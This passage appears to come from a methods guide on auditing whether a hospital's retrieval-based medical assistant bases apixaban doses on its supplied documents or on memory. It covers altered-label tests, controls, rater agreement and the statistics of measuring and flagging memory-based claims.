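Asking the assistant what would change its answer can't replace changing the facts and checking whether the answer changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes identifying the facts behind the current answer from naming a realistic change that would make a different answer appropriate. An assistant might correctly write, based on the label, that this woman would get 5 mg if she weighed 75 kg, but have chosen her actual dose because of her frailty.

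The cues should resemble what doctors find in real notes. Afolabi and colleagues used only explicit hints and recommend that later studies try contradictory vital signs, inconsistent laboratory results and details that belong to another patient. In a test about apixaban dosing, a nurse's note might give the patient's weight as 57 kg and a clinic letter might give it as 75 kg. The best reply would point out the conflict. If the assistant just picks one weight, its explanation should at least state which.

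For every run, the tester saves the dose, reasons, citations and retrieved passages. The tester runs each case several times because the reasons vary between runs. Bolla and colleagues asked six models each question ten times and compared the key concepts each model named across runs. On average, only 3 to 14% of the concepts named in either of two runs appeared in both, although the answers were much more consistent. The overlap is probably this low partly because the models worded the same concept differently.

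Running seven versions of each of 100 cases ten times produces 7,000 replies. That is manageable only if the tester can query the assistant with a program instead of typing each question.

### Changing the documents

To test whether the rule comes from the label, the tester replaces the 60 kg limit with 50 kg everywhere it appears in the collection, including titles, tables and worked examples. Abbas and colleagues learned from their own mistake that titles matter. Their software also misread some numbers, for example extracting "000" from "4,000". Replacing every "60" in a drug label could similarly change a volume in millilitres, so a person should read every edited passage.

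The edit is informative only for patients whose dose depends on it, which means those who weigh more than 50 kg but no more than 60 kg and meet exactly one of the other two criteria. The change should also be modest, because a good model ought to reject an implausible weight limit such as 5 kg.

Abbas and colleagues discarded the 19 to 24% of results in which the answer gave neither the true nor the false value. Someone testing a medical assistant should count these answers, because it matters to a doctor whether the assistant declines to give a dose. Answers that follow the altered label but warn that it looks wrong should also have a separate category.

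Only someone who controls the documents can run this part of the test. A hospital can edit a copy of its own protocols, but it would have to ask the supplier of a closed product to edit that product's documents.

Altered documents must never reach a system used in patient care. Mo and colleagues found that models mostly accepted trials in which the treatment was a poison, so an assistant can't be relied on to reject a label with a slightly wrong weight limit. The tester needs a separate copy of the system, with its own document index and no connection to patient records or to the screens that doctors use. It also helps to keep a list of every altered file, delete the copy afterwards, and search the live collection for the false limit. These precautions come from ordinary engineering practice, not from the faithfulness studies.

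### Controls

An assistant may recommend a different dose when it is run again on the same case, so the tester also runs the unedited cases repeatedly with the same settings. Khan and Bhuyan advise anyone who edits inputs and counts changed outputs to report how often outputs change without an edit, and to show that this baseline is zero rather than assume it. If adding the current dose to the notes changes the recommendation in 12% of cases, but 5% of unedited re-runs also differ from the first answer, only about 7 percentage points are due to the added dose.

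Irrelevant edits show whether the act of editing disturbs the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* uses demographic descriptions at the start of a case for this check. Age would be a poor choice for apixaban because it is one of the criteria, but the patient's former job should make no difference. In the documents, the tester could change the storage temperature of the tablets. Afolabi and colleagues replaced text with the word REDACTED, and they recommend comparing it with a neutral placeholder in case the word itself affected the answers.

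The test also needs cases that the model cannot answer from memory, to show whether it can use the documents at all. Mo and colleagues checked that their made-up treatment names weren't in a standard dictionary or in medical articles on Wikipedia. The tester could likewise give apixaban an invented name throughout a copy of the label and change the limits to, say, 74 years, 68 kg and 1.9 mg/dL, because the model might recognise the apixaban rule by its original limits.

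If the assistant applies the invented drug's rule correctly but still uses 60 kg when the apixaban label has been changed to 50 kg, its memory is the likely cause. If it gets both wrong, it may simply be bad at applying dosing rules.

Finally, the tester asks for each limit with no documents in the input, to find which values the model can recall without them. The tester should keep the results for those values separate from the rest. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory far more often when it could recall the value, so a single average would depend heavily on the share of such values in the test.

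### What physicians can and cannot judge

Physicians and pharmacists can judge whether the dose is right for the patient, whether the cited passage supports each statement, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. At least two people should rate each answer independently, and the hospital should report how often they agree. Only 26 of the 94 studies with human raters in Zhao and colleagues' review did so.

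Physicians who rate an answer can't see where the dose in it came from. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians to score answers and to flag invented facts and silently corrected errors. The physicians flagged invented facts in at most 0.7% of ratings for any model, and silent corrections in at most 3.3%. These low rates suggest that visible mistakes of these kinds were rare. But each physician saw only one answer per model to each question, with no altered version for comparison, so they would not have noticed a hidden influence.

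Even raters who can see the altered documents make mistakes. Abbas and colleagues gave three people 120 questions with the altered passages and the answers, but did not mark the disputed number. Among the answers with a majority verdict, the verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the answer contained the false value from the passages, but the raters attributed it to the model's memory. Most of those answers also included an objection to the source. For doses, software can compare the numbers so that people can concentrate on the replies that are hard to classify.

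Agreement from another model is no substitute for a faithfulness test. In Bolla and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time, but only about 9% of the concepts they cited were the same.

### Working out the numbers

Suppose the assistant makes 300 cited claims that contain a value from the label, and 24 of them keep the original value after the tester has changed it in the documents. The measured rate of claims from memory is 24 ÷ 300, or 8%. Abbas and colleagues use the Wilson interval to show the uncertainty in such a rate. With *p* as the rate, *n* as the number of claims and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

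interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 24 out of 300, the interval runs from about 5.4% to 11.6%.

This calculation treats every claim as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. The 300 claims might come from 100 answers, and claims in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. Khan and Bhuyan account for this by resampling whole questions instead of single claims. If the correlation within an answer were 0.3, the 300 claims would carry about as much information as 188 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 4.9% to 12.8%.

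An apixaban assistant repeats the same few limits for every patient, so 300 claims may test only four or five numbers. Even with resampling, the interval then reflects only how consistently the assistant treats those numbers. It doesn't show how the assistant would handle another drug.

The hospital might also want the assistant to flag claims that seem to come from memory. Let *c* be the cost of missing such a claim divided by the cost of a false flag, and let precision be the share of flags that are right. In units of one false flag, the average gain from each flag is:

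gain = precision × *c* − (1 − precision)

As Abbas and colleagues show, flagging therefore pays only if:

precision > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

The threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad and about 17% when a miss is five times as bad as a false flag. A false flag might make a doctor spend one minute checking the label. Most misses do no harm, because the remembered dose is right. But if one miss in 200 led to an error as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of a doctor's time, the average miss would be as bad as losing five minutes, and *c* would be 5.

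The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues report for their detector is 45%, with Qwen2.5-14B. That is below the threshold when *c* is 1 but well above it when *c* is 5. With *c* at 5, flagging about a third of this model's claims cut the total cost by 46%. The benefit varied by model, and when *c* was 3, flagging did not reduce the total cost for three of the six.

Precision also depends on the share of claims that come from memory. In that analysis, about 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims did. If the share were only 8%, a detector that separated the two kinds of claim equally well would have a precision of about 22%.

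| Policy | Precision | Pays if one miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Best reported detector, 20% of claims from memory | 45% | 1.2 false flags |
| Equally good detector, 8% of claims from memory | 22% | 3.5 false flags |
| Flag every claim, 8% of claims from memory | 8% | 11.5 false flags |

If one miss is worse than 11.5 false flags, flagging every claim is better than flagging none, and the hospital could simply tell doctors to check every dose against the label.

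A real product would probably do worse than the 22% in the table, because Abbas and colleagues specified which number their detector should examine. When the detector had to search all the numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its score fell from 0.760 to 0.668 (guessing scores 0.5). The detector also needs the model's token probabilities, which the leading closed models don't provide.

### What a pass would mean

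If the assistant passes every part of the test, the hospital can reasonably expect that, for similar patients, the dose will change when a stated reason changes in a way that matters under the rule. It can also expect the assistant to follow a revised label once the new text is in the collection and the search finds it. The test could still have missed some failures. Even if none of 300 claims kept the original value, the Wilson interval for the failure rate extends to about 1.3%.

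An assistant that follows a misprinted protocol would pass this test despite giving the wrong dose, so the hospital has to test accuracy separately. A pass also would not show what the assistant relies on when the label and its memory agree, or whether it counts the criteria rather than recalling memorised doses.

The result is also specific to the collection of documents tested. Khan and Bhuyan found that rates varied widely between collections, and they warn against quoting the rate from a single collection as a property of the model. Bolla and colleagues likewise regard such measures as a way to screen models, not to certify them.

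The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the document collection changes substantially. A new search engine, a different way of splitting documents or a reworded instruction to the model could also alter the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that hospitals track versions, repeat their audits periodically and decide in advance what would make them withdraw a system. Suppliers can update a model without telling anyone, so it makes sense to run a small fixed set of cases every week or so to help detect such changes.

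Small changes will be hard to detect. With 300 independent claims in each round, the hospital would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 8% to 15%, but only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise to 11%. Using the same patients each time improves these odds, as long as the hospital keeps the cases private so the supplier can't tune the assistant to them.
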